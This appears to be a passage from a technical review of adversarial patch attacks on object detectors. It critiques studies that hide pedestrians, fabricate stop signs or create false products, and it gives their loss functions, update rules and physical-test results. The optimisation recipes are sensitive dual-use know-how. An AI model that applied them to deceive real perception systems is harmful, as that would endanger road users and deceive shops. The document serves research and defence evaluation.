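They change the patch at each iteration by

$$\delta := \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\, y))\big)$$

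where $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ is an image with true boxes and classes $y$, $t$ is a random transformation of the patch, $h_\theta$ is the detector and $J$ is its loss. The gradient $\nabla_\delta J$ shows, for each pixel, which direction raises the loss and how steeply. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the steepness, so every pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$ before clipping. For DPatch, they use

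$$\delta := \delta - \alpha \nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\, \hat{y})$$

with the false label $\hat{y}$, a minus sign because the attacker wants this loss to fall, and no clipping.

With the true labels, each of the five real objects in the example has its own responsible prediction, with an objectness error, a box error and a class error. An objectness of 0.9 is nearly correct, so its loss is only $-\ln(0.9) = 0.105$. If the patch lowers the objectness to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6. For all five objects, the sum rises from 0.5 to 23, and the average rises from 0.105 to 4.6. Hiding objects now helps the attack under both summing and averaging, because the average covers five predictions instead of 10,646.

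Lee and Kolter slightly overstate the case when they write that every grid cell overlapped by a true box contributes. YOLOv3 has only one responsible prediction per object, though one is enough for the argument to hold.

The new objective rewards any kind of detector error, not only suppression. A misplaced box or a wrong label on a real car raises the loss, and so does a false detection on an empty road. Hiding an object is among the errors that raise it more, but low mAP after such training doesn't show how much of the damage is suppression.

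### The comparison on YOLOv3

Lee and Kolter trained both kinds of patch against a YOLOv3 model for COCO, for 300,000 iterations each. They repeated the training from five random starting points and kept the best result, so a weak DPatch is probably not due to one unlucky start. They then measured mAP at three confidence thresholds.

| Patch | mAP at threshold 0.001 (%) | mAP at 0.1 (%) | mAP at 0.5 (%) |
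|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

Without clipping, both patches nearly disabled the detector. The new objective reduced mAP to about zero within 5,000 iterations. With DPatch, mAP levelled off after about 50,000 iterations, at roughly 3% on the smaller samples used to track training and 9.21% on the full validation set. Lee and Kolter consider this mostly consistent with the original DPatch results, given the different detector and dataset.

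With clipping, DPatch lowered the detector's mAP at the lowest threshold from 55.4% to 39.6%, so the detector kept more than 70% of its original score. The AP for trains was still 69%. Lee and Kolter call this patch only marginally better than a random image. If they are right, much of the drop might come from pasting any large square into the picture, sometimes on top of an object. Their tables don't include results for the random image, so the size of this effect is unknown.

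Their own clipped patch did much more damage but also left many objects detected. At the lowest threshold, the AP for cars was still 35%, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the patch suppresses "virtually all the detected objects". They also conclude that the attack lowers mAP from 55.4% to single digits. At the threshold of 0.001, however, the clipped patch lowered mAP from 55.4% to 13.8%. On the full validation set, it reached single digits only at the threshold of 0.5, where mAP started at 40.9%.

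The new patch may produce false detections too. Lee and Kolter observe that their clipped patch developed zebra stripes, and at the lowest threshold zebras had the lowest AP of any class, at 1.27%. Boxes labelled "zebra" on the patch would lower the precision for that class, just as false bike detections may have done for bikes in the DPatch experiments. Lee and Kolter don't report which classes the detector assigned to the patch, so this explanation is a guess.

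They do report that the patch attracted most of the high-scoring boxes in a plot for one randomly chosen image, although its optimization used no label for a box there. The similar clustering that Liu and colleagues found on DPatch is therefore not evidence of an effect specific to the targeted objective. Clustering may still be part of how a patch hides objects.

### Separating clipping from the objective

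In the table, DPatch's effect is about 30 percentage points smaller in the clipped test than in the unclipped one, and the new patch's is about 14 points smaller. These drops don't measure the effect of clipping alone, because Lee and Kolter changed several conditions at once. In the unclipped test, they fixed both patches in the top left corner at 120 × 120 pixels, about 8% of the image. In the clipped test, they also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, all of which make the attacker's task harder, whatever the pixel values. They don't report a test with a clipped patch in a fixed corner, which would have isolated the effect of clipping.

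There are reasons to think clipping accounts for much of the difference. The first layer of a network like YOLOv3 multiplies each pixel by a weight, so a pixel value of 50 contributes 50 times as much as a white pixel. Later layers combine these numbers over larger and larger areas, so a few enormous values near the patch could swamp the normal signal from objects well beyond it. A patch with such values could hide a horse even if the objective gave little reward for doing so. Liu and colleagues' comparison of a fixed and a randomly placed "bike" patch also suggests that position alone matters little, though they tested it on Faster R-CNN.

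On this reading, the mAP figures in the original DPatch paper are low in large part because the patches used pixel values that no camera could produce. That is plausible for the "tv" and "cow" patches, but Lee and Kolter didn't repeat those experiments, and Liu and colleagues don't mention clipping or report the range of their pixel values.

Comparing the two patches under the same conditions is a fairer test of the objective. At the lowest threshold, mAP was about 9 points lower with the new patch than with DPatch in the unclipped test, and about 26 points lower in the clipped test. The clipped result is the best evidence that the DPatch objective is a poor way to hide objects, because both patches in that test had realistic pixel values and underwent the same random changes.

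Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the two formulas also use different step rules. DPatch's steps are proportional to the gradient, so they shrink as the loss levels off, while the new method uses only the gradient's sign and its steps stay large. In the averaged version of the worked example, the remaining slope from the real objects is about 0.0004 once the detector recognizes the patch. An update proportional to that slope would barely change the pixels, but a sign update could still move each of them by the full $\alpha$. Some of DPatch's weakness could therefore come from its step rule.

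Lee and Kolter say that tuning the training settings didn't help the clipped DPatch much. For the unclipped one, they mention trying a lower learning rate and a faster decay, both of which make small steps smaller. They don't mention training a DPatch with sign updates, which would be the natural check. A second test would keep the false label and the DPatch update but give the no-object term a much larger weight. A sharp fall in mAP would then directly confirm their explanation.

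### The printed patch in front of a webcam

Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam in natural light while YOLOv3 ran on the live video. The patch removed detections of objects it didn't touch. It also worked on moving objects, as long as the patch stayed still. They believe this was the first physical demonstration of such an attack, since earlier physical patches had to overlap the object.

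The effect weakened with distance. When they placed the patch at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to remove distant detections, and it failed on objects the detector reported with enough confidence. They show example frames but don't report how many frames or objects were affected, so the test demonstrates that a printed patch can hide things at a distance, but not how reliably.

These limits matter for the danger they have in mind, a sign on the pavement that hides pedestrians, cars and road signs from a self-driving car. In the clipped digital test, the patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in an image 416 pixels wide, or about 19% to 29% of the width. A roadside sign would usually look much smaller to the car's camera, and the pedestrians it was meant to hide could be across the street.

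The webcam test also used only the patch trained on true labels. Lee and Kolter didn't print a DPatch, so the test can't show whether a targeted patch would produce its false detection in front of a camera, or what would happen to the detections of other objects if it did.

### The untargeted comparison and an observation without a count

Lee and Kolter limit their conclusion to the untargeted case, in which the attacker doesn't care what the detector reports as long as it is wrong. They suggest that an untargeted attack is generally as serious as a targeted one, which is reasonable if the attacker wants to disable the detector. But this leaves open how well a targeted patch produces a chosen false detection, and what it hides in the process.

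Lee and Kolter's DPatch baseline may nevertheless be close to a targeted attack. They don't say which class they gave the box on the patch. Liu and colleagues used class 0 for untargeted patches, but YOLOv3 has no background class. Unless Lee and Kolter marked all 80 COCO classes as absent, they must have given the box a real class, which would make the training effectively targeted. The result for the clipped DPatch would then apply fairly directly to targeted patches.

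Lee and Kolter's claim most relevant to targeted patches is a single remark that, in practice, the detector often finds the patch with high confidence without losing its other detections. They give no count of images, no confidence scores and no comparison of the objects found with and without the patch. The mAP of 39.6% shows that the detector still found many real objects, but it might have recognized the patch in almost every image or in almost none. If it recognized the patch, the result supports their explanation that recognition satisfies the objective. Otherwise, the clipped DPatch failed at both tasks and the explanation remains untested.

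## The view that a false detection is the aim

Liu and colleagues disagree with Lee and Kolter about how well a targeted patch hides real objects, but both teams count hidden objects as a success. Some attackers don't need to hide anything. A false stop sign on a roadside wall could make a self-driving car brake even if its detector still finds every pedestrian. Researchers who study creation attacks therefore measure how often the chosen object appears, and they consider an attack fully successful even if the detector also reports all the real objects.

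### False stop signs on cupboards and posters

Eykholt and colleagues proposed a creation attack in the same 2018 paper as their stop-sign poster. The attack uses a sticker meant to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign where there is none. They suggested that attackers could use such stickers to flood a road-sign detector with false signs.

Their training raises a box's confidence to 0.2 and then raises the probability of "stop sign" in that box. At their detection threshold of 0.1, a box with a confidence of 0.2 needs a class probability above 50% to count as a detection. In their printed formula, the class probability matters only while the confidence is below 0.2, which is the reverse of their description and probably a misprint. They placed the sticker at a random position in each training image so that it would work anywhere in a scene.

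Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They call these results preliminary because they spent much less time on this attack than on hiding real signs. The results depended heavily on the sticker's size, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. Using several copies also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If each of four stickers worked independently in only 30% of frames, at least one would work in 76% of them.

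Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, reached higher rates with what they call an "appearing attack", using a single printed poster, 60 cm on each side, trained against YOLOv3. A poster that fills much of the picture from nearby shrinks to a few pixels at 25 metres, so they trained it for both cases. Each update changed the whole poster when it was small in the training image but only its centre when it was large, so the finished poster has one pattern nested inside another.

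Zhao and colleagues filmed the poster with phones and counted the frames in which YOLOv3 reported the false stop sign. On a cloudy day, the attack worked in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. At 10 to 15 metres, it worked in over 70% of frames at angles of up to 45 degrees. When the camera faced the poster straight on, the success rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the rate fell rapidly beyond 15 metres, which they attribute to reflections.

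The attack that hid a real stop sign by putting stickers on it showed the opposite pattern. It worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres. This makes sense because a poor view makes any object harder to detect, which helps an attacker hide a real sign but hinders one trying to make a false sign appear.

### An objective with no term for real objects

Zhao and colleagues train the poster to minimize

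$$1 - C_{N_p} + \beta \sum_j \left|p_{N_p,j} - y_j\right|^2$$

where $N_p$ is the prediction at the poster's position, $C_{N_p}$ is its confidence, $p_{N_p,j}$ is its probability for class $j$, $y_j$ is the value the attacker wants for that probability, and $\beta$ is a weight. They recalculate $N_p$ for every frame because the poster moves within the picture.

They write that minimizing this loss also makes the detector less likely to detect other objects. The formula supports this only for other classes in the same box. Minimizing the loss makes the detector less likely to label the poster a kite, but the loss has no term for a pedestrian across the street. Real objects add nothing to this loss, whereas they still added something to the YOLOv3 loss with the DPatch label. A poster trained this way could still hide a pedestrian, but only as a side effect.

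Creating a false detection also requires changing less of the detector's output than hiding a real object does. Zhao and colleagues point out that YOLOv3 reports an object if any one of its three grids detects it. They targeted only the finest grid, which detects small objects and relies on the fewest pixels, because they considered it the easiest to fool. A false stop sign needs only one confident box out of 10,647, while hiding a real sign requires weakening every box that detects it, on all three grids.

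### Three attacks from one training loss

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, show how much the choice of label matters. They use a detector's ordinary training loss for three attacks and update the image by

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x'_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}^*(x'_t; O^*)}{\partial x'_t}\right)\right]$$

where $x'_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $O^*$ is the label, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss or its negative, and $\Pi$ keeps the image close to the original. The table shows what they put into this formula and the results for a YOLOv3 model trained on Pascal VOC, whose mAP was 83.43% without an attack.

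| Attack | Label | Effect on the loss | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | No objects at all | Lowers it | 0.31 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | The detector's own boxes with wrong classes | Lowers it | 4.58 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | The detector's own boxes with wrong classes | Lowers it | 1.73 |
| Fabrication | The detector's own output on the clean image | Raises it | 1.41 |

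The vanishing label is the DPatch label with its one box removed. Without that box, getting the patch detected no longer helps the attacker, and the only large errors left come from real objects that the detector still reports. This fits Lee and Kolter's argument that the box on the patch draws the optimization away from hiding real objects.

The fabrication attack raises the loss on the detector's own clean output, without using a false label. This untargeted objective is much like the one Lee and Kolter used to hide objects. Missed objects and false boxes both raise this loss, so the result depends on which raises it more. In the earlier YOLOv3 example, hiding five objects raised their summed loss from 0.5 to 23, while giving 100 empty predictions an objectness of 0.99 would add 460. Chow and colleagues sum the errors, so false boxes raise the loss more easily unless the no-object weight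 is very small. If the errors were averaged, those 100 false boxes would add only about 0.04, and hiding objects would raise the loss more.

An attacker can't choose the class or position of the false objects with this method. Chow and colleagues describe the output as a large number of imprecise boxes with high confidence. The mAP is still almost as low as for the vanishing attack, where the detector reports nothing.

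These attacks alter the whole image, changing each pixel by at most about 8 of 255 brightness levels. So they can change the pixels of the car they are meant to hide, or of the empty road where a false car should appear, which a patch on a wall cannot do. The results show what each objective rewards, but not that a patch could achieve the same effect at a distance.

### Copying the features of a real object

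Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, wanted to create one chosen object in any image, including an image with no objects in it. They replace the false label with a photograph of the target, such as a dog. They run the detector on this photograph, record the output of an internal layer, and then alter the victim image until it produces similar features in that layer. The loss is

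$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_i \left|w_i^c \, w_i^s \,(v_i^{adv} - v_i^g)\right|^2$$

where $v_i^{adv}$ and $v_i^g$ are channel $i$ of the features of the altered image and of the dog photograph, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature map. The weight $w_i^c$ is large for channels that raise the detector's score for "dog". The weight $w_i^s$ is large where the photograph produces strong features, which is mostly where the dog stands.

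The second weight is small over most of the image, so the loss hardly depends on what the detector finds there and doesn't directly reward hiding a real object or keeping it visible. However, an object standing where the dog stood would probably have its features overwritten.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with eight target classes each, changing every pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. YOLOv5 reported the chosen object in 99.8% of the attacks and Faster R-CNN in 42.1%, ranging from 27.2% for cows to 55.7% for cats. On a set of driving photographs, the attack on Faster R-CNN worked 90.5% of the time. They also adapted TOG to raise the objectness and target-class scores directly. On the COCO images, that version succeeded 17.2% of the time against Faster R-CNN and 0.2% against YOLOv5.

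An attack counts as a success in this study if the detector reports the target object. The study reports no check on where the false object appeared or how many of the real objects the detector still found. It is good evidence that an attacker can make a detector report a chosen object by slightly changing the whole image, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the output stays the same.

### Sixty printed patches in 1,011 photographs

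*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), from the research organization MITRE, is the largest test of printed creation patches in this group. Its patches target ten COCO classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. For each class, the researchers trained a round and a square patch against each of three detectors, Faster R-CNN and the one-stage models SSD and RetinaNet, which makes 60 patches.

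The training objective is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\, y')\right]$$

where $t$ places patch $p$ in a COCO image $x$ at a random position, size and angle, $f_\theta$ is the detector and $y'$ is the target class. The code came from ShapeShifter, an earlier attack that produced stop signs a detector finds but labels as something else. Braunegg and colleagues removed its limits on shape and colour. They trained each patch for 500 iterations, at any rotation and at sizes from 5% to 50% of the image.

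They then printed the patches 10 inches across and gave three random ones to each of 20 volunteers. In the summer of 2019, each volunteer photographed the patches with a phone in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors. The 1,011 photographs each contain one patch, which typically covers about 2% of the picture. The printed patch isn't flat in about a quarter of them.

Braunegg and colleagues call a detection on the patch a "fooling event" if it meets these conditions:

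- its confidence is above 0.30;
- its box has an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch;
- its box is no more than twice the size of the patch.

The IoU limit is low because patches often produce clusters of small boxes, and a limit of 0.50 would reportedly have lowered the rates only slightly. The size limit is meant to exclude correct detections, such as that of a bench with a patch lying on it. A fooling event is targeted if its label is the patch's target class. The score is the share of patches in the test images with at least one fooling event.

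Before printing the patches, they also pasted each one digitally into 15 COCO images. The table gives the white-box rates for the pasted and the photographed patches.

| Detector | Target class, pasted (%) | Target class, photographed (%) | Any class, pasted (%) | Any class, photographed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

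Braunegg and colleagues conclude that patches become less effective when photographed in the real world, but much of the difference may come from how much of the image the patches covered. When a pasted patch covered less than 10% of the image, Faster R-CNN reported the target class only 7% of the time. The rate was 64% for patches covering 10% to 20% and 83% for larger ones. SSD and RetinaNet showed the same trend. Only a third of the pasted patches covered less than 10% of the image, but 947 of the 1,011 photographed ones did.

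Faster R-CNN reported the target class for 15% of the small photographed patches, about twice its rate for small pasted ones. Size alone could therefore explain the fall from 50% to 17%. The other detectors' rates fell even among small patches, from 3% and 5% when pasted to about 1% when photographed, so size alone doesn't explain their results.

Larger patches might have done much better in the photographs too. In 11 photographs, a patch trained on Faster R-CNN covered at least 10% of the picture, and the detector reported the target class in all 11. Eleven photographs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that an attacker who can print a large poster has a better chance than the 17% average.

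### Kites, doughnuts and the shape of the card

The any-class rates are higher partly because a detection with any of COCO's 80 labels counts. The labels also depended on the patch's shape. In the pasted images, the detector often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. In the photographs, round patches were labelled "kite", "umbrella" and sometimes "frisbee" or "sports ball", while square ones were labelled "TV", "handbag", "book" and "kite". Braunegg and colleagues suspect that kites are common because they share the patches' bright colours. If so, a brightly coloured card with no adversarial pattern might also produce many of these detections.

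Training a patch against a particular detector made little difference to whether that detector reported an object. Faster R-CNN reported an object on 43% of the photographed patches trained against it and on 33% of those trained against RetinaNet, though it gave the RetinaNet patches their intended label only 1% of the time. RetinaNet reported an object on 29% of its own patches and on 34% of those made for Faster R-CNN. The adversarial patterns may transfer well between detectors, or they may matter less than the card.

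Shape made a larger difference. Faster R-CNN detected an object on 59% of the round patches trained against it but only 26% of the square ones, although both sets had the same target classes. Different volunteers photographed the two sets in different places, so the scenes could explain part of the gap. Braunegg and colleagues also report that the any-class rate was highest for patches seen at a very steep angle, where the pattern is hardest to read. For Faster R-CNN, that rate was 78%, based on nine photographs.

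Some of the any-class detections may also be of real objects. If a person's box is the same size as the patch's box and overlaps a fifth of it, the IoU is 0.11, so a correct detection of that person counts as a fooling event.

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test a defence, but it also partly tests the pattern's role. The defence, DisPatch, uses an image generator to repaint the photograph in two checkerboard halves, then compares the result with the original and replaces only the regions that changed most. The paper tests DisPatch and four earlier defences, SAC, Jedi, NutNet and PAD, on APRICOT's 873 test photographs. The table gives success rates averaged over Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet.

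| Defence | Target class reported (%) | Any class reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 42.4 |
| SAC | 3.0 | 41.1 |
| Jedi | 3.3 | 33.7 |
| NutNet | 3.3 | 25.0 |
| PAD | 1.7 | 33.8 |
| DisPatch | 1.3 | 24.8 |

PAD is the most informative here because it paints suspected patches black. Ma and colleagues observe that Faster R-CNN and SSD still recognized some of the black regions as objects. PAD removed about four fifths of the target-class detections but only a fifth of the any-class detections. If the printed pattern had caused most of the any-class detections, blacking it out should have removed more of them. This suggests that the pattern produces the chosen label, while the card's outline is often enough to produce some label.

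This evidence has two problems. PAD may not cover the whole patch, and in some of Ma and colleagues' examples with other kinds of patches it removed only a small part. Their description of a successful attack also omits APRICOT's limit on box size. If they didn't apply the limit, the bench under the patch would count as a false detection both before and after the defence. Leaving it out might explain why their any-class rate for Faster R-CNN without a defence is 59%, compared with 43% in the original study.

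Ma and colleagues call their tests white-box, but they used versions of the three detectors from a different software library, which Braunegg and colleagues hadn't used to train the patches. The 8.2% may therefore understate how well a patch works against the exact model it was trained on.

### A printed picture as a control

A plain card of the same size, shape and colours would show how many any-class detections need no adversarial pattern. For target-class detections, the natural comparison is a printed photograph of the object. Some APRICOT patches contain regions that look like the target, such as apple-like shapes in an "apple" patch. If an ordinary picture of an apple also made Faster R-CNN report an apple in 17% of photographs, optimizing the patch would not have increased the rate. The patch might still be useful to an attacker if people didn't recognize the apple in it.

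Braunegg and colleagues argue that a patch can resemble its target and still be adversarial if it attracts the detector more strongly than a real object would. They cite Brown and colleagues, whose patches influenced a classifier more than a real object did. APRICOT doesn't include printed pictures or plain cards, so it can't show whether the same is true of detectors.

Braunegg and colleagues trained two models to find patches, one using adversarial examples and the other using patches of random noise. Tested on the APRICOT photographs, the two models had almost the same AP, at 94.3% and 93.6% with an IoU threshold of 0.5. A detector can therefore learn to pick out these cards from their outline, colour and texture. The researchers didn't test whether an ordinary COCO detector would report noise cards as kites.

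Zhao and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison between an optimized pattern and a real object. They filmed a genuine stop sign under the same conditions as their altered ones, to check that their hiding attack wasn't succeeding merely because YOLOv3 detects signs poorly from the side. YOLOv3's detection of the real sign didn't decline significantly as the angle increased, but their false stop sign, a trained poster, worked best from the front. So at wide angles, YOLOv3 seems to have detected the poster less reliably than the real sign. This counts against the idea that an optimized pattern always triggers a detector more strongly than a real object does, though it doesn't make the attack harmless.

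### Real objects in the APRICOT photographs

APRICOT has a labelled box for every patch but none for the cars, people and benches around it, so researchers can't use those labels to count how many real objects a detector missed.

The photographs do show that a detector still reports other things when a patch is present. In one of their defence experiments, Braunegg and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN model that they hadn't used to train any of the patches. It produced 4,428 detections in the 873 test photographs, and only 273 were fooling events, which leaves nearly five other detections per photograph. Some of these may be mistakes, and the model might have made more without the patch.

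Besides labels, measuring suppression would have required the volunteers to photograph each scene twice, with and without the patch. This comparison is easy in a digital test because the researcher has both versions of each image.

### Creating products in a shop without staff

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran such a digital test, then a physical one, in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*. In fully unmanned stores, cameras identify products so that customers can pay automatically. A patch that causes a false product detection could create errors in stock records or trigger a discount. Na and colleagues trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to recognize 21 snacks and 10 kinds of fruit, then made patches to hide a product, create a false detection, or change the label the detector gives a product.

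For a creating patch, the main part of the loss is

$$L_{adv} = 1 - \max(y_{obj} \cdot y^t_{cls})$$

where $y_{obj}$ is a box's objectness and $y^t_{cls}$ is its score for the target class. As in the poster attack, only the best false box matters, and there is no reward for hiding real products. Further terms favour smooth patterns, printable colours and colours similar to those of the target product. The colour term raised the success rate on fruit from 44% to 48% at most.

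Na and colleagues also tested squares of random noise. They calculated mAR with IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The table gives the digital results for patches whose training started from a plain grey square.

| Detector and products | Target class created, noise (%) | Target class created, patch (%) | mAR, no patch (%) | mAR, noise (%) | mAR, creating patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, snacks | 0.3 | 34.7 | 99.8 | 87.3 | 60.4 |
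| YOLOv5, fruit | 0.6 | 44.6 | 99.6 | 86.7 | 68.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, snacks | 2.3 | 20.4 | 99.8 | 76.4 | 68.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, fruit | 2.0 | 47.3 | 98.1 | 75.2 | 66.5 |

Noise almost never produced the target class, so the trained pattern was responsible for the chosen label. APRICOT lacks this control for its own target-class rates. Na and colleagues counted only the target class, so the control does not show how often noise produced other labels.

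The YOLOv5 results also cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' explanation for why their adapted TOG attack failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raising objectness and the class score together pulls the pixels in conflicting directions, because YOLOv5 computes both in the same layer. Na and colleagues raised the product of the two scores and succeeded fairly often. Their patches were visible and could change pixels by much more than 16 brightness levels, so a conflict may still matter for faint changes, but it doesn't prevent creation attacks in general.

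In a physical mock-up of a shop, the creating patches made YOLOv5 falsely detect the target in 24.0% of video frames for snacks and 44.6% for fruit. The hiding patches succeeded more often, in 69.1% and 77.6% of frames, but they were placed on the products they were meant to hide. Patches meant to change a label succeeded in only about 10% of frames, because they had to remove the correct label and produce the chosen one in the same box.

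Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the target class. In the digital tests, the detector reported one kind of fruit in every attempt, and the most successful snack target in 79% of attempts. In the mock-up, it never reported some target classes. An attacker who can choose any product is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who needs a particular product.

Creation patches transferred poorly. Patches trained on Faster R-CNN created the target detection on YOLOv5 in only about 1% of digital tests. When Na and colleagues trained a substitute model on the target detector's outputs and made patches against that model, the rate rose to about 11% for snacks and 21% for fruit. In the original DPatch results, by contrast, a patch trained on one detector reduced the other's mAP almost to zero. Attacks that degrade a detector's output in general seem to transfer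 more easily than attacks that produce one chosen label.

All four recall figures fell further with a creating patch than with noise, although the objective didn't reward this. The additional loss was 27 and 18 percentage points for YOLOv5, but only 8 and 9 for Faster R-CNN, even though Faster R-CNN reported the false fruit slightly more often. If the false detections themselves caused the detectors to miss real objects, the losses would probably be more alike.

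Na and colleagues placed the patches at random, so some landed on products and others on the background. When a patch lay on a product, the false box often grew to about the size of that product, which suggests the detector had relabelled the product. When a patch lay on the background, the false box stayed about as large as the patch. They don't report recall separately for these cases, so the additional loss could come entirely from products the patch touched, or partly from products elsewhere on the shelf.

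## What it takes to hide an object the patch does not touch

Lee and Kolter's objective rewards hiding, and their patch hid more than DPatch did. But a better objective helps only if the patch's pixels can affect the scores of objects elsewhere in the image. Non-maximum suppression can't remove the box of a pedestrian far from the patch, so the patch usually has to change the features the detector uses to calculate the pedestrian's score.

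### Pixels outside the box

The receptive field of a score is the part of the image that can affect it. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so receptive fields grow from layer to layer and often extend far beyond the object. Detectors benefit because the surroundings provide context. A blurred shape on a road, for example, is more likely to be a car than a boat. An attacker can exploit this dependence on context to lower an object's score with a patch that does not touch it.

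Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, attacked 13 detectors by changing only the background. For each group of objects in a COCO image, they placed three small rectangles near the objects without touching them, and changed the pixels inside the rectangles too slightly for people to notice. One version of the attack lowers the objectness of correct region proposals. The table shows its effect on Faster R-CNN with five image networks, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

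| Image network | Layers | mAP, no attack (%) | mAP, random noise (%) | mAP, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 |
| MobileNet | 28 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 31.6 |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 47.7 |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 39.9 |
| ResNet152 | 152 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 |

The loss of mAP grows with the number of layers, from about 12 points to 32. This trend would be expected if the attack works through receptive fields, since deeper networks generally have larger ones. But the networks also differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

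Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested more directly whether a patch can hide an object it does not touch. They put a visible patch of 100 × 100 pixels in the top left corner of a 416 × 416 image and trained it to make YOLOv2 miss one chosen class. For each class, they used only Pascal VOC images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. They also excluded false detections on the patch from the scoring, so those boxes couldn't lower the AP.

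With a separate patch for each image, mAP fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white square or random noise in the same place left mAP at about 76%. AP fell from 83% to 48% for trains but only from 76% to 71% for dining tables. Patches that had to work on unseen images did almost as well, reducing mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%. On KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, such patches lowered AP from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

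Saha and colleagues then limited YOLOv2's receptive field by replacing the filters in its later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which process each position without using its neighbours. This model's mAP was 59.55% without a patch and 59.57% with one trained against it. The patch had no effect once its pixels could no longer influence the objects' scores, which is good evidence that patches affect the ordinary model through its receptive field. However, the limited model's mAP without a patch was 17 points lower than the ordinary model's.

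A milder defence penalizes the detector during training if features outside an object's box influence that object's score. It preserved nearly all normal accuracy, but a patch still reduced mAP from 76.09% to 64.84%.

Not all of these losses are suppression, because the main attack lowers the probability of the chosen class and leaves objectness alone. YOLOv2 might still have detected a train but labeled it as something else. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues trained patches to lower objectness, and mAP fell from 76.04% to 58.49%. A corner patch can therefore weaken the detection of an object far from it as well as change the object's label.

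### Attention in DETR

DETR, a detector from 2020, has a transformer after its convolutional layers. The transformer treats each position in the feature map as a token, a list of numbers describing that part of the image. It then updates every token using information from all the others, by a method called attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

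Each token has a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ is the dimension of a query. The more closely a token's query matches another token's key, the more weight the other token's value gets in the first token's output. Softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one.

Attention resembles an image classifier more than it resembles YOLO's list of boxes in that a larger weight for one token leaves less for the rest. Suppose an image has 625 tokens that all match a pedestrian's query equally well. Each gets a weight of 0.16%. If the patch raises its match score by 10, its weight becomes 97%, and the pedestrian's token consists almost entirely of information from the patch, however far apart the two are in the image.

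Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, trained patches to hide objects the patches did not touch. Their attention loss trains the patch to match the queries of all tokens in the transformer's first layer. They combined it with an ordinary loss that pushes DETR to label everything as background, and also tested each loss separately. The patches were 64 × 64 pixels and covered less than 0.64% of the image. In scoring, they ignored any detection with more than half of its box on the patch.

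| DETR model | mAP, no patch (%) | Ordinary loss (%) | Both losses (%) | Attention loss only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| ResNet50, finer feature map | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| ResNet101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| ResNet101, finer feature map | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

The most surprising result is in the last column, where the attention loss reduced one model's mAP to 2.05% even though it contains nothing about boxes or classes. Liu and colleagues' idea that a patch can outcompete the real objects describes DETR's attention fairly well, though it is wrong for YOLO, which scores boxes separately. But a patch can capture attention without appearing in the output, and in the tests with both losses, the attacker wanted DETR to report nothing at all.

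An attacker with an ordinary objective might not find this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that, in the inner layers of DETR's encoder, a small change in the tokens typically affects the output about 20 times less through the attention weights than through the values. This is because softmax's output hardly changes when one match is already far ahead of the others or far behind. Training therefore works mostly through the values, even though a large enough change in the weights would do more damage. Whether a targeted patch would capture attention is an open question, because a DPatch label has no term for attention either, and Lovisotto and colleagues didn't train a patch to create a false object.

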